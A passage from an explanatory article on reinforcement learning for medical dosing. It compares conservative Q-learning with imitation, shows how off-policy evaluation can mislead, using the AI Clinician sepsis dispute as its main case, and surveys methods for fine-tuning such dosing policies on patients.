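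*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained CQL on mixtures of expert and random moves by simulated robots. Performance fell as the share of random moves rose. CQL could have the same problem with records from a hospital where a few specialists dose insulin well and everyone else does it badly.

### When to prefer imitation

Imitation is the natural alternative, since it also stays close to past practice. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the two mathematically. They scale the total return so that it never exceeds 1. Up to constants and logarithms, the most that imitation can lose compared with the best policy is

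(C\* − 1) × H/2 + S × H/N

where S is the number of states, N is the number of recorded decisions and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. C\* measures how well the records match the best policy: it is the highest ratio between how often that policy would produce a state and dose and how often the records contain them. It equals 1 if the records come from the best policy.

At γ = 0.9, H is 10. If C\* is 1.02, the first term is 0.1. Collecting more records doesn't reduce it, because a policy that copies the clinicians perfectly also repeats their mistakes. The corresponding limit for conservative reinforcement learning shrinks towards zero as the number of records grows.

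If the records come from the best policy, reinforcement learning has no general advantage over imitating the recorded decisions. It can still help when only a few decisions are critical, because it can learn from the rewards that several choices are good enough the rest of the time. It also has an advantage in long tasks if the data include some mistakes and recoveries as well as good decisions.

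The researchers tested this on several simulated tasks, including three with a robot arm. The table shows success rates. "Tuned" means they adjusted CQL using only the recorded data. The noisy datasets were the same size as the expert ones.

| Task | Imitation, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33% | 23% | 52% | 92% |
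| Close, open and grasp | 17% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 15% | 12% | 24% | 86% |

The gains on noisy data are large, but the expert was a script, and the noise came from deliberately varying it. Clinicians' records are probably closer to another set of tests, which used human demonstrations with a robotic hand. There, tuned CQL beat imitation at hammering (78% against 71%), matched it at handling a pen, and did worse at opening a door (79% against 86%). Neither method could move an object to a target. Untuned CQL did worse than imitation on the other three tasks.

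A simple way to improve imitation is to copy only the most successful examples. Kostrikov and colleagues compared this with other methods on nine walking and running tasks and six mazes. In the mazes, few or no recorded runs were good from start to finish, so a program had to combine good parts of different runs.

| Method | Average score, walking and running | Average score, mazes |
|---|---|---|
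| Imitation | 52 | 17 |
| Imitation of the best 10% of runs | 74 | 22 |
| TD3 with behaviour cloning | 75 | 27 |
| CQL | 78 | 51 |
| IQL | 77 | 63 |

On the walking and running tasks, copying the best runs did nearly as well as reinforcement learning. Copying is riskier with patients because the best 10% of hospital stays will mostly belong to people who were less ill, and a program that copied only their doses would learn how to treat mild cases.

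Reinforcement learning is most promising for dosing when treatment involves many linked decisions, clinicians vary their doses for reasons found in the records, and the reward reflects what matters to patients. Long-acting insulin partly meets the first condition, since each dose affects the next few days. If a ward follows one titration table closely, or has only a few hundred patients, imitation is probably better, and the table itself may be better still because staff can check it. Even where reinforcement learning looks suitable, a study should compare it with well-tuned imitation, because a policy that beats only untuned or ordinary Q-learning may be no better than copying the clinicians.

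## Can past records show whether a new policy is safe?

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate how patients would fare on a policy's doses before anyone receives them. It uses the records of past patients whose doses clinicians chose. It can expose some bad policies, but it provides only weak evidence that a policy is safe, mainly because few of those patients received the doses the policy would have chosen.

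### Reweighting past patients

Importance sampling relies on the patients who happened to receive the policy's doses, and counts them more heavily if clinicians rarely gave those doses. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, write the estimate as

value = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w_N G_N) / N

where G is a patient's return and N is the number of patients. The weight w multiplies one ratio for each decision in the patient's treatment:

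w = π(*a*₀|*s*₀)/β(*a*₀|*s*₀) × π(*a*₁|*s*₁)/β(*a*₁|*s*₁) × …

Here β is the probability that clinicians gave the recorded dose in the recorded state, and π is the probability that the new policy would give it. Many learned policies always choose the same dose in the same state. For these, π is either 1 or 0, so a patient whose recorded dose differs from the policy's choice even once gets a weight of zero.

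Suppose a policy would give everyone in some state a treatment that clinicians gave to 5% of them. Each patient who received it has a weight of 1/0.05, or 20. In a test set of 100 such patients, about five would typically have received it, but by chance eight did, and seven of them survived. The estimated survival is 7 × 20/100, or 140%.

Weighted importance sampling avoids such impossible results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

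value = (w₁G₁ + … + w_N G_N) / (w₁ + … + w_N)

This gives 7/8, or 88%, but the method is biased in small samples. If only one patient has a weight above zero, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that patient's return. The bias shrinks as more patients match.

Both versions require that, in each state, clinicians sometimes gave every dose the policy would choose there. They also need the correct β, which researchers have to estimate because hospitals don't know it. Small errors in that estimate multiply across steps, so if it is 10% too low at each of 12 steps, the weight comes out 3.5 times too large.

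*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* used its estimate of the clinicians' dosing habits to predict mortality in patients whose records had been held back, then compared the prediction with their actual mortality. This is a sensible check because a large gap would mean that practice had changed or that the patient states left out something important. A small gap is reassuring about the clinicians' own policy, but less so about a policy that doses differently.

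### Twelve decisions in a row

Suppose that at each step, clinicians have a 60% chance of giving the dose a fixed policy recommends. Over 12 steps (two days at four-hour intervals), every dose would match for only 0.6¹², or about 0.2%, of patients. The plain importance-sampling estimate would then use the outcomes of only about 22 patients out of 10,000. The table shows how many of the 10,000 would have fully matching doses in other cases.

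| Chance of a match at each step | 4 steps | 12 steps | 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,296 | 22 | 1 |
| 80% | 4,096 | 687 | 180 |
| 90% | 6,561 | 2,824 | 1,501 |

If about 80% of the 22 patients survived, the 95% interval would extend about 17 percentage points either side. Narrowing it to 2 points either side would require roughly 700,000 patients.

The effective sample size expresses this loss as a single number. A common formula is

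(w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²)

If 22 patients have equal weights and the rest have zero, the effective sample size is 22. Unequal weights among those 22 would lower it further. If one patient out of 100 has a weight of 50 and the others have 0.5 each, the effective sample size is only about 4, even though no patient has zero weight.

Gottesman and colleagues measured the problem on sepsis records from MIMIC-III. Their test sets had 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Even a policy that always gave the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167. The 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients. In theory, the rare long stay that does match gets a huge weight to make up for the long stays that don't, but a sample of 25 may not include one.

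A policy that stays close to current practice is easier to evaluate from past records. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* describes policies that made recommendations only where clinicians already treated similar patients in different ways. The effective sample sizes for evaluating these policies were 705 to 785, compared with about 1,000 for current practice.

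### Predicting outcomes instead

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) needs no matching patients and no estimate of β. It trains a model to predict the return under the policy, with a target for each recorded step of

*r* + γ × Q(*s′*, π(*s′*))

where π(*s′*) is the dose that the policy would give next. Training repeats until the Q-values settle. The policy's estimated value is then the average of Q(*s*₀, π(*s*₀)) over the patients' first states.

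FQE differs from Q-learning only in using the next dose that the policy being evaluated would choose, instead of the dose with the highest Q-value. For the man with pneumonia, the reward was 0.6 and the highest next Q-value was 4.0, which gave a Q-learning target of 4.2. If that policy would choose a dose with a Q-value of 3.6, the FQE target is 0.6 + 0.9 × 3.6, or 3.84.

FQE can use every step of every patient's treatment, so its estimates vary much less than those of importance sampling. But the model has to accurately estimate the value of the doses the policy would choose. If the policy chooses 40 units and no patient received 40, FQE's value for that dose is a guess, as it was with Q-learning. FQE can also repeat errors in the data, as it did when it overestimated policies trained on binned records.

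Doubly robust estimation starts with a model's prediction and uses importance sampling to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over patients of

Q(*s*, π(*s*)) + w × (*r* − Q(*s*, *a*))

Suppose the model predicts 90% survival on a treatment that 5 of 100 patients received, and four of the five survived. Their survival rate was 10 points below the prediction, and each of the five has a weight of 20. The correction is 5 × 20 × (−0.1)/100, or −10 points, so the estimate falls to 80%.

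The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the model or β is right. For several decisions, it applies the correction at each step, using a formula that Yu and Huang (2023) give in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*. They warn that the method still depends on how well the model estimates the values. The weights also still multiply over a long stay.

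Gottesman and colleagues found that a learned policy's estimated value in their sepsis data depended on the evaluation method. They scored survival as +100 and death as −100, discounted so that a policy with no deaths would score about 50. A model-based estimate put the learned policy at about 70, higher than a policy with no deaths would score. The learned policy also ranked above the clinicians under the weighted doubly robust method, which used the same model. This apparent advantage disappeared when they used weighted importance sampling without the model.

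None of these methods corrects for a factor that nobody recorded. On the invented ward, where the records don't show who was eating, all four would rate 20 units as safe for everyone.

### The AI Clinician's claimed advantage

The best-known test of these methods is the AI Clinician. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes how it was developed on 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III. The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and grouped the values of 48 variables at each step into 750 states. At each step, the policy chose one of 25 treatments, which combined five dose levels of fluids with five of blood-pressure drugs. The lowest level was no dose, and the other four each contained a quarter of the non-zero doses that clinicians had given.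 The reward, given at the end, was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

Weighted importance sampling on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals gave an estimated value of 56.9 for the clinicians' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more blood-pressure drugs, which patients would have received 30% of the time instead of 17%.

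These values translate roughly into death rates. The discount factor was 0.99 per step, so survival after 14.5 steps, about the average in the Boston data, counts as 87 instead of 100. The clinicians' 56.9 then corresponds to about 17% of patients dying, close to the 16.4% who died in hospital. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to less than 2%.

A 90% fall in sepsis deaths is hard to believe. According to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a randomised trial found that mortality was about the same with less fluid and earlier blood-pressure drugs as with more fluid. The trial assigned one strategy to each whole group, while the AI Clinician adjusts treatment to each patient, so some benefit is possible, but it would have to come almost entirely from choosing the right patients for each treatment.

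The evaluation also had some technical weaknesses. A policy that always gave its recommended treatment would have left most patients with a weight of zero, so Komorowski and colleagues assumed that it gave that treatment 99% of the time and one of the other 24 treatments 1% of the time. This gives every patient some weight, but patients whose treatment differed from the recommendations still have very little. In the example with 12 steps and a 60% match, the change raises the effective sample size from about 22 to 28, if clinicians' other choices are spread evenly.

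The researchers also built 500 candidate policies and kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit, which favours policies whose estimates were high by luck. Testing the chosen policy in other hospitals helped guard against this. They then kept one policy fixed and estimated the clinicians' habits in 500 ways. The policy's lower limit was above the clinicians' upper limit in 66.4% of these estimates, so the result depended on how the patients were grouped.

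### The policy that gave no drugs

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the original paper's 500 models, a policy that gave no fluids and no blood-pressure drugs strangely scored higher than the clinicians. Gottesman and co-authors, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had reported the same problem on similar data in May 2018, five months before the AI Clinician was published.

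A policy of giving neither treatment is judged only on patients who received neither, and they were less ill to begin with. Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician could benefit in a similar way. If doctors treated a very sick patient aggressively and the patient died, the death might not count against the policy if it recommended something else. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* gives an extreme case in which a policy that withholds treatment from every critical patient could score very well, because clinicians almost never do this and the deaths in the records would get weights near zero.

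Leaving out mismatched patients causes bias when no matched patients were equally ill, or when the recorded state misses part of how ill the patients were. Both are likely for patients in severe shock who received no treatment. Otherwise, leaving patients out doesn't cause bias, because matched patients who were equally ill get larger weights to replace them.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the no-drug estimate covered only the healthiest patients, but argued that this could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because it recommended more blood-pressure drugs than the clinicians gave. This answers the simplest form of the objection, but the method had still ranked withholding treatment above ordinary care, which makes its other rankings hard to trust.

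They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. They offered this as evidence that the policy avoided rare treatments. In the other 237 states, however, clinicians chose the recommended treatment 5% of the time or less, so the records probably contain few long stays in which every treatment matched the policy's recommendation.

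Another check in the reply used the AI Clinician's model to simulate 2.5 million patients receiving the clinicians' treatments. The model predicted 22.47% mortality, against 22.5% in the data. This match doesn't show that the model accurately predicts mortality under the treatments the AI Clinician recommends.

Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the AI Clinician and described a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied, fairly, that Jeter's model was a different one, trained on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and that one patient's case proves little. They also called the AI Clinician "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and said it needed prospective testing.

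Three of the AI Clinician's developers also helped write *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which concludes that learning from past records is most reliable when used to refine existing practice rather than discover new treatments. The AI Clinician's claimed advantage was far larger than a refinement would normally produce.

### Why agreement goes with survival

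Komorowski and colleagues' other main finding was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. It rose as the doses moved further away in either direction, producing a U-shaped plot. The plot would look much the same if the policy were useless, even though it seems to show that following the policy saves lives.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients have mild sepsis, receive a small dose and have a mortality of 5%. The other 300 are severely ill and receive a large dose. Their mortality is 40%, but would be 60% on the small dose. A policy of giving everyone the small dose would raise the number of deaths from 155 to 215. It could still look safe in the records, because mortality is 5% among patients who received the dose it recommends and 40% among those who received more.

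The other side of the U can arise in a similar way. A policy tends to recommend large doses for patients who look sickest in the records. Patients who received less than the recommended dose therefore include many of the sickest, who are more likely to die whatever the dose.

Gottesman and colleagues tested the plot with two obviously bad policies, one that chose treatments at random and one that never treated anyone. Both produced U-shaped curves, and for blood-pressure drugs the curves were indistinguishable from that of the learned policy. This was partly because most doses were small and a few were very large, so the typical doses in all but the top category were close to zero on the plot. The gap between the actual and recommended dose therefore mostly reflected the actual dose.

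The AI Clinician seems to have the same problem. Patients received close to the recommended dose of blood-pressure drugs 58% of the time. But clinicians gave none 83% of the time and the policy recommended none 70% of the time, so both doses must have been zero at least 53% of the time. Nearly all the matches were therefore at times when neither the clinicians nor the policy called for the drug.

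The plot also averaged the gap between the given and recommended doses over each patient's stay. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged in their reply that a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less would count as a perfect match. Adding up the absolute gaps instead gave a different result.

Jeter and colleagues noted that the plots differed between datasets. In the Boston data, giving up to 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended was associated with nearly double the mortality, while in the other hospitals' data it was associated with no difference. Komorowski and colleagues attributed this partly to the small Boston test set and partly to real uncertainty about how much fluid patients need, either of which makes the plot a poor guide to dosing.

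Researchers still report better outcomes among patients whose care matched a policy. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, which used reinforcement learning to choose the intensity of herbal prescriptions, found an association between following its policy and staying in remission. It cautions that patients whose care matched the policy may simply have had their treatment better managed in other ways.

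### What doctors did with the advice

Later studies examined how doctors respond to such recommendations. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 patient cases each on a computer. For some cases, the doctors saw the AI Clinician's doses, with or without a simple explanation. For others, they saw what other doctors had prescribed or no advice.

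The AI Clinician's advice shifted prescriptions by an average of 90 mL an hour for fluids and 0.05 micrograms per kilogram a minute for blood-pressure drugs. Adding an explanation made little difference. Doctors who said the explanations were useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than others. The doctors changed their doses despite limited enthusiasm for using such a system. On a scale from 1 to 5, senior doctors rated their likelihood of using one at 2.16 on average, and doctors in training at 2.55.

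In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 critical care physicians each made decisions on six written cases for which experts had scored the possible treatments. The physicians' choices shifted towards the AI's advice but did not significantly improve in quality. Physicians corrected poor advice more easily when the system presented it directly with fewer options.

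Both studies measured prescriptions for patients described on paper, so they can't show whether the policy improves survival. Expert scores are also an uncertain standard. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to sepsis advice, describes the effect of treatment on individual patients as "largely unknowable". But the results make accurate evaluation more important, because if a hospital overrates a policy, the policy's advice can change doses even when doctors make the final decision.

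### Distinctions that the data must keep

If a hospital groups or simplifies its records too much, evaluation can fail whatever method is used. Suppose half the patients have a glucose of 190 and half have 240, but the released data list both only as 180 to 250. In each group, clinicians gave half the patients 20 units of insulin and the other half 28. The released data can't be used to evaluate a policy that gives 20 units at 190 and 28 at 240, because they don't distinguish the two groups.

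In the released data, 50% of patients on each dose have a good reading the next morning. The data would be identical whether the policy's choice works for 90% of patients and the opposite choice for 10%, or the reverse. The hospital couldn't determine which is true, even with data from a million more patients.

*What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) works out exactly which distinctions released data must keep for a single decision. It assumes that the full history contains everything that influenced both the dose and the outcome. A policy's value can then be determined from the released data only if π/β, the importance weight for each dose, is the same for all histories that the release merges into one record. In the example, the weight for 20 units is 1/0.5 = 2 for patients at 190 and 0 for those at 240, so the policy's value cannot be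 determined from the band alone.

The condition can fail even when the policy treats everyone in a merged group alike, because clinicians may have treated them differently. This is a concern for systems like the AI Clinician, which reduce 48 variables to 750 states. Policies can also be sensitive to how patients are grouped. Gottesman and colleagues grouped sepsis patients into 100 states, then repeated the grouping from four other random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatments, and with 200 states, agreement fell to 14%.

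Comparing two policies may require less detailed data than estimating the value of either one. If both policies give the same doses to patients in a merged group, that group's unknown contribution to each policy's value cancels out in the comparison. A hospital could therefore decide which comparisons it wants its data to support before releasing them.

Lee and colleagues also give a method for adding a few extra categories to an existing data release. In 24 tests on KuaiRec, a recommendation dataset, using up to 64 categories per record reduced the range of possible answers by a median of 93%. Their theorem covers one decision, but sepsis treatment involves many, so the requirements for a dosing dataset would probably be stricter.

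### Auditing a policy's responses

An audit tests how a policy responds when researchers change a patient's measurements. Ren and Liao (2026) presented one in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* at the November symposium of the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA). They use "toxic mimicry" to mean copying a harmful pattern from the records.

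In the main example, doctors and a family choose comfort care for a dying patient, and the doctors stop the blood-pressure drugs while the patient's lactate, a sign of poor circulation, may still be rising. A program trained on such records could learn to reduce the drugs as lactate rises, even for patients whom doctors are trying to save.

Ren and Liao audited two policies trained on MIMIC-III by changing patients' measurements and comparing the responses with sepsis guidelines. One policy, MedDT, reduced blood-pressure drugs as lactate rose, which contradicts the guidelines. The other combined conservative Q-learning with two further safeguards, and its responses were consistent with the guidelines.

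They argue that FQE can't detect this problem because it assesses only imitation. That claim is too strong, because FQE does use patients' outcomes, but it can easily miss the problem. If patients in comfort care died at every recorded dose, reducing the drug would barely lower the policy's estimated value. Removing these patients before training also helps. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose doctors had stopped their blood-pressure drugs and who died within 24 hours of the end of data collection.

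An audit like this tests the direction of a response better than its size. A policy could correctly increase the drug as lactate rises and still give three times the right dose. Changing lactate alone may also create an implausible patient, whose lactate suggests severe shock while all other results are normal.

### Rejecting a policy and approving one

A single clear failure can be enough to reject a policy. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the learned policies favored an approach that clinicians had hardly tried. A doctor can reject that recommendation without any estimate of its value. A low estimated value can also justify rejecting a policy if the effective sample size is large and confounding is unlikely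 to explain the result.

Approving a policy requires evidence that serious harm is rare, and a few matching patients can't provide it. If none of the 22 patients who matched the policy for 12 steps had severe low glucose, the true rate could still be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 matching patients without a single case, which would require records from about 138,000 patients. Even then, the result would hold only if the records included everything that influenced both the doses and the outcomes.

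## What happens when a policy keeps learning on patients?

If clinicians nearly always gave 24 units of insulin to patients like the man with pneumonia, their records can't show how he would do on 28. A policy that keeps learning can give 28 units, record his glucose the next morning and adjust its estimate. Confounding is also less of a problem in these new results because the program chooses the dose from the recorded state. Something a doctor noticed but didn't write down can affect the dose only if the doctor overrules the program.

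Further learning can also fit the policy to one person. Two patients with the same weight, kidney function and glucose may need quite different doses, which becomes clear only from how each responds. A fixed policy can partly account for this if its state includes earlier doses and readings, but a policy that keeps learning can also change how it calculates a dose from them.

The drawback of learning on patients is that a person receives every dose the program tries. In simulations, policies trained on old records often get worse when they start learning online, sometimes for thousands of decisions.

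### Why performance drops at first

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, traced this early drop to the low values that conservative training produces. Suppose 24 units has a true value of 8 for patients in the man's state, but training has lowered the estimate to 2. The policy still chooses 24 units because every other dose has an even lower estimate. Once online learning begins, the program tries 32 units and gets a return of 4. That is half the true value of 24 units but more than the estimate of 2, so the policy switches to 32. It then rarely gives 24 units, so it collects few results that could correct its low estimate for that dose.

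In the earlier one-decision example, conservative Q-learning (CQL) raised the value of the most common dose. But over many decisions, the target for each dose includes the value of the next dose, so underestimating one dose's value can also lower the estimates for earlier doses.

In a simulated task where a robot picks up an object, Nakamoto and colleagues found that CQL's average Q-value was far below the true returns. When online learning began, the Q-values jumped and the robot's success rate fell. The success rate recovered as the Q-values reached the right scale. The problem was worse when the training data had little variety, as would be the case with records from a ward that follows one titration table. In a maze task with data from a single scripted route, CQL did not recover from the drop, but with varied data its Q-values needed little correction.

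### Copying the doses that worked best

An early remedy was to let the policy copy only doses that somebody had actually given. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *AWAC*, weight each recorded dose by its advantage, which is its Q-value minus the policy's average value in that state. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Update the Q-values, using the dose that the current policy would give next.
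2. Train the policy to copy the doses in the data, weighting each one by exp(advantage/λ).
3. Use the policy to choose new doses, and add the results to the data.

If two doses have Q-values of 8 and 4, each record of the better dose counts about 55 (e⁴) times as much as a record of the other when λ is 1, but only about 2.7 times as much when λ is 4. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) later used the same kind of weighted copying.

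Older methods fitted a separate model of the behaviour policy and kept the learned policy close to it. Nair and colleagues found that this model fitted worse as new data arrived, and the learned policy improved very slowly. Letting the policy move further from the model brought back the early drop in performance.

AWAC learned to rotate a pen with a simulated five-fingered hand in 120,000 steps, or about 20 minutes of practice. It also improved steadily on three real robots, which turned a valve, opened a drawer and moved an object. Each robot had a mechanism that automatically reset the task before every attempt.

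### A floor under the values

Cal-QL changes CQL so that the penalty stops once a value falls below that of past practice. CQL lowers the average Q-value of the policy's doses relative to the recorded ones. Cal-QL replaces that part of the formula with

average of max(Q(*s*, *a*), V_past(*s*)) − average of Q(*s*, *a*) in the records

where V_past(*s*) is the return that patients in state *s* achieved under their clinicians. Once Q is below V_past, lowering it further no longer reduces the first average, so the penalty has no effect.

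Suppose past practice had an average return (V_past) of 6 in the man's state. The penalty can then lower the value of 24 units from 8 to 6, but not to 2. If 32 units returns 4, the policy stays with 24. A new dose that returns 7 could still displace it, but the loss would be 1 instead of 4. This protects against doses worse than past practice. V_past is fairly easy to estimate because it is the average of the returns that actually occurred, so confounding doesn't distort it, although it may be wrong in another hospital.

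Nakamoto and colleagues compared methods on 11 simulated robot tasks. Regret measures how far performance fell short of the best possible during online learning, on a scale where 1 is worst.

| Method | Average score before online learning | After | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| AWAC | 16 | 20 | 0.82 |
| Standard online learning with old data added | – | 23 | 0.86 |

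For patients, the regret matters at least as much as the final score, because it includes results for people treated while the policy was still learning. AWAC did well in its own paper but scored zero on all four maze tasks here, which is also a reason to be cautious about such benchmarks.

### Mixing old and new records

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, showed that a few changes let standard online learning make much better use of old data. Their method, RLPD, draws half of each training batch from the old records and half from the new ones. If a hospital has 100,000 old records and 200 new ones, and batches of 256 are sampled at random from all of them, only about 40% of batches would contain any new records. With RLPD, every batch would contain 128 new records.

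The second change, layer normalisation, rescales the numbers inside the network to a fixed size. The Q-value then satisfies

|Q(*s*, *a*)| ≤ ‖*w*‖

where ‖*w*‖ is the overall size of the weights in the network's last layer. The value of an untried dose can still be wrong, but it can't grow without limit as the dose rises. RLPD also trains ten sets of Q-values and makes many updates for each new observation.

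Ball and colleagues tested RLPD on 21 simulated tasks with numerical inputs, and it matched or beat the best earlier methods. On a door-opening task, it scored 2.5 times as high as those methods. When the researchers kept only 22 expert demonstrations and removed layer normalisation, it learned nothing.

However, RLPD starts with an untrained policy. It took roughly 10,000 steps to catch up with pretrained methods, and on a ward with one dose a day and nine-day stays, that many steps would mean treating about 1,100 patients. A hospital could apply the same changes to a pretrained policy, as Nakamoto and colleagues did with Cal-QL. Even then, 200 new outcomes would count as much in training as 100,000 old ones, so a few chance recoveries after a bad dose could change the policy substantially.

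*Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) replaces RLPD's random sampling with a method that selects the records most useful for improving the current policy.

### Newer remedies

Much recent work assumes that the old data are no longer available, as could easily happen if a hospital buys a trained policy but can't obtain the patient records used to train it. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) found that removing the old data often caused a sharp early drop in performance. Neither making more updates per observation nor collecting some new data before the first update reliably prevented the drop. Cal-QL helped on two maze tasks, but not consistently.

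Their own method keeps the policy close to its offline version at first, then gradually releases it. The policy maximises

Q − β × (distance from the offline policy)

where the distance is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the doses have changed. β starts high and falls steadily to zero. For a fixed β, the best policy gives each dose in proportion to its old probability times exp(Q/β).

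In the example where 24 units has a value of 2 and 32 units a value of 4, suppose the offline policy would give 24 units to 95% of patients and 32 units to the other 5%. At β = 4, only 8% would get 32 units. At β = 1 it would be 28%, and at β = 0.5 it would be 74%. The restriction gives new outcomes time to correct the value for 24 units. If they haven't done so when β reaches zero, the policy will still switch to 32 units, the worse dose.

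ANCHOR had the best average final success on six simulated tasks and greatly reduced the early drop. It helped most when the offline policy was already good, which suits medicine if the policy starts out roughly as competent as clinicians. Cho and colleagues' theoretical explanation fits medicine less well. It assumes that a small change in the policy causes a proportionally small change in the states that follow, but a single large overdose of insulin can put a patient into a coma.

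Researchers still disagree about what a policy should keep from offline training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, keep the policy but drop the offline Q-values, and briefly train a new set before fine-tuning. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, blame the model of past behaviour instead. If this model keeps training after the old data are gone, it learns to imitate the program's own recent choices and forgets the original ones. Freezing it gave better results on seven groups of simulated tasks. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds that no method is best everywhere, and uses some of the limited online trials to find out which policies will improve most.

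None of this has removed the early drop in performance. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a pool of policies with different levels of caution and lets a program choose among them at each step. In 24 runs with simulated robots, performance still fell at first. It took a median of 12,000 steps to recover, and the slowest run took 38,000. The paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback or delaying large updates.

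The same paper found that the best level of caution depended on how much the online task differed from the old data. When the two matched, cautious policies scored 86 on average after fine-tuning and optimistic ones scored 57. When the researchers changed the physics and rewards, the cautious policies scored 34 and the optimistic ones 68. In a hospital with unfamiliar patients, the policy that adapts best may therefore also be the one that takes more risks.

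### From simulated robots to patients

At one dose a day and nine days per patient, 12,000 steps would take about 1,300 patients. With seven decisions a day, as in the Shanghai insulin system, it would take about 190 patients, but their doses would overlap heavily. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a separate learning phase before the main one. In one set of tests, this phase lasted 25,000 steps, which would take about 2,800 patients on daily doses.

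Unlike a robot, a patient can't be returned to the same starting point after a failed attempt. If a patient gets 40 units of insulin on Monday, he starts Tuesday with much of it still active. Even if he recovers fully, he will be in a different state when he gets his next dose.

Rare harms are also hard to learn from. Suppose severe low glucose affects 0.5% of patients on the usual dose and 1.5% on a new one. If 50 patients receive the new dose, there is a 47% chance that none of them has a severe episode. If none does and their average glucose improves, the program will rate the new dose more highly, even though it triples the risk. Other harms, such as a death weeks after treatment for sepsis, come too late to guide the next decision.

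### Learning for one patient or for all

A personal update changes the policy for one patient, using that patient's results, and a shared update changes it for everyone. If a ward treats 100 patients a month for nine days each and records one result per patient per day, a shared policy gets 900 results a month, while a personal policy gets nine over the patient's whole stay.

A common statistical compromise starts with the dose that suits similar patients and gives more weight to the patient's own results as they accumulate. If the patient's needs stay constant, the weight on their own results after n days is

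n / (n + σ²/τ²)

where σ is the random error in one day's estimate of the right dose, and τ is how much the right dose varies between patients. With σ = 8 units and τ = 4 units, the patient's own results get half the weight after four days and 69% after nine. By then, the man with pneumonia is probably going home, and the infection that raised his need for insulin has cleared. Personal learning makes more sense for someone with type 1 diabetes, who will take insulin for life.

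In personal learning, the patient who takes the risk can also benefit from it. In shared learning, the first patients may receive worse doses so that later patients get better ones. A faulty shared update can also affect every patient the next morning, while a faulty personal update affects only one.

Gazi and colleagues describe a cycle of use and revision. In that cycle, a dosing system could make small updates for individual patients during treatment and leave updates shared across patients for the reviews between periods of use.

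### Insulin doses that adapt to virtual patients

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a customised UVA/Padova simulator to study how a mealtime insulin policy can learn from an individual patient. They first trained one policy on an average virtual patient, randomly varying its doses, until its performance was stable. They then trained a separate copy on each of 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual adolescents for 180 simulated days.

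The policy adjusts a standard formula instead of choosing a dose from scratch:

dose = carbohydrate/ICR + (glucose − target)/ISF − active insulin

ICR is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers, and ISF is how far one unit lowers glucose. Suppose a patient with an ICR of 10 and an ISF of 35 eats 70 g of carbohydrate, with a glucose of 190, a target of 120 and 1 unit still active. The formula gives 7 + 2 − 1 = 8 units. The policy multiplies each part by a number between 0.2 and 2. Doubling the first two parts would give 17 units, so this range leaves room for a serious overdose. During personal training, a further rule allowed only increases when glucose was high and only decreases when it was low.

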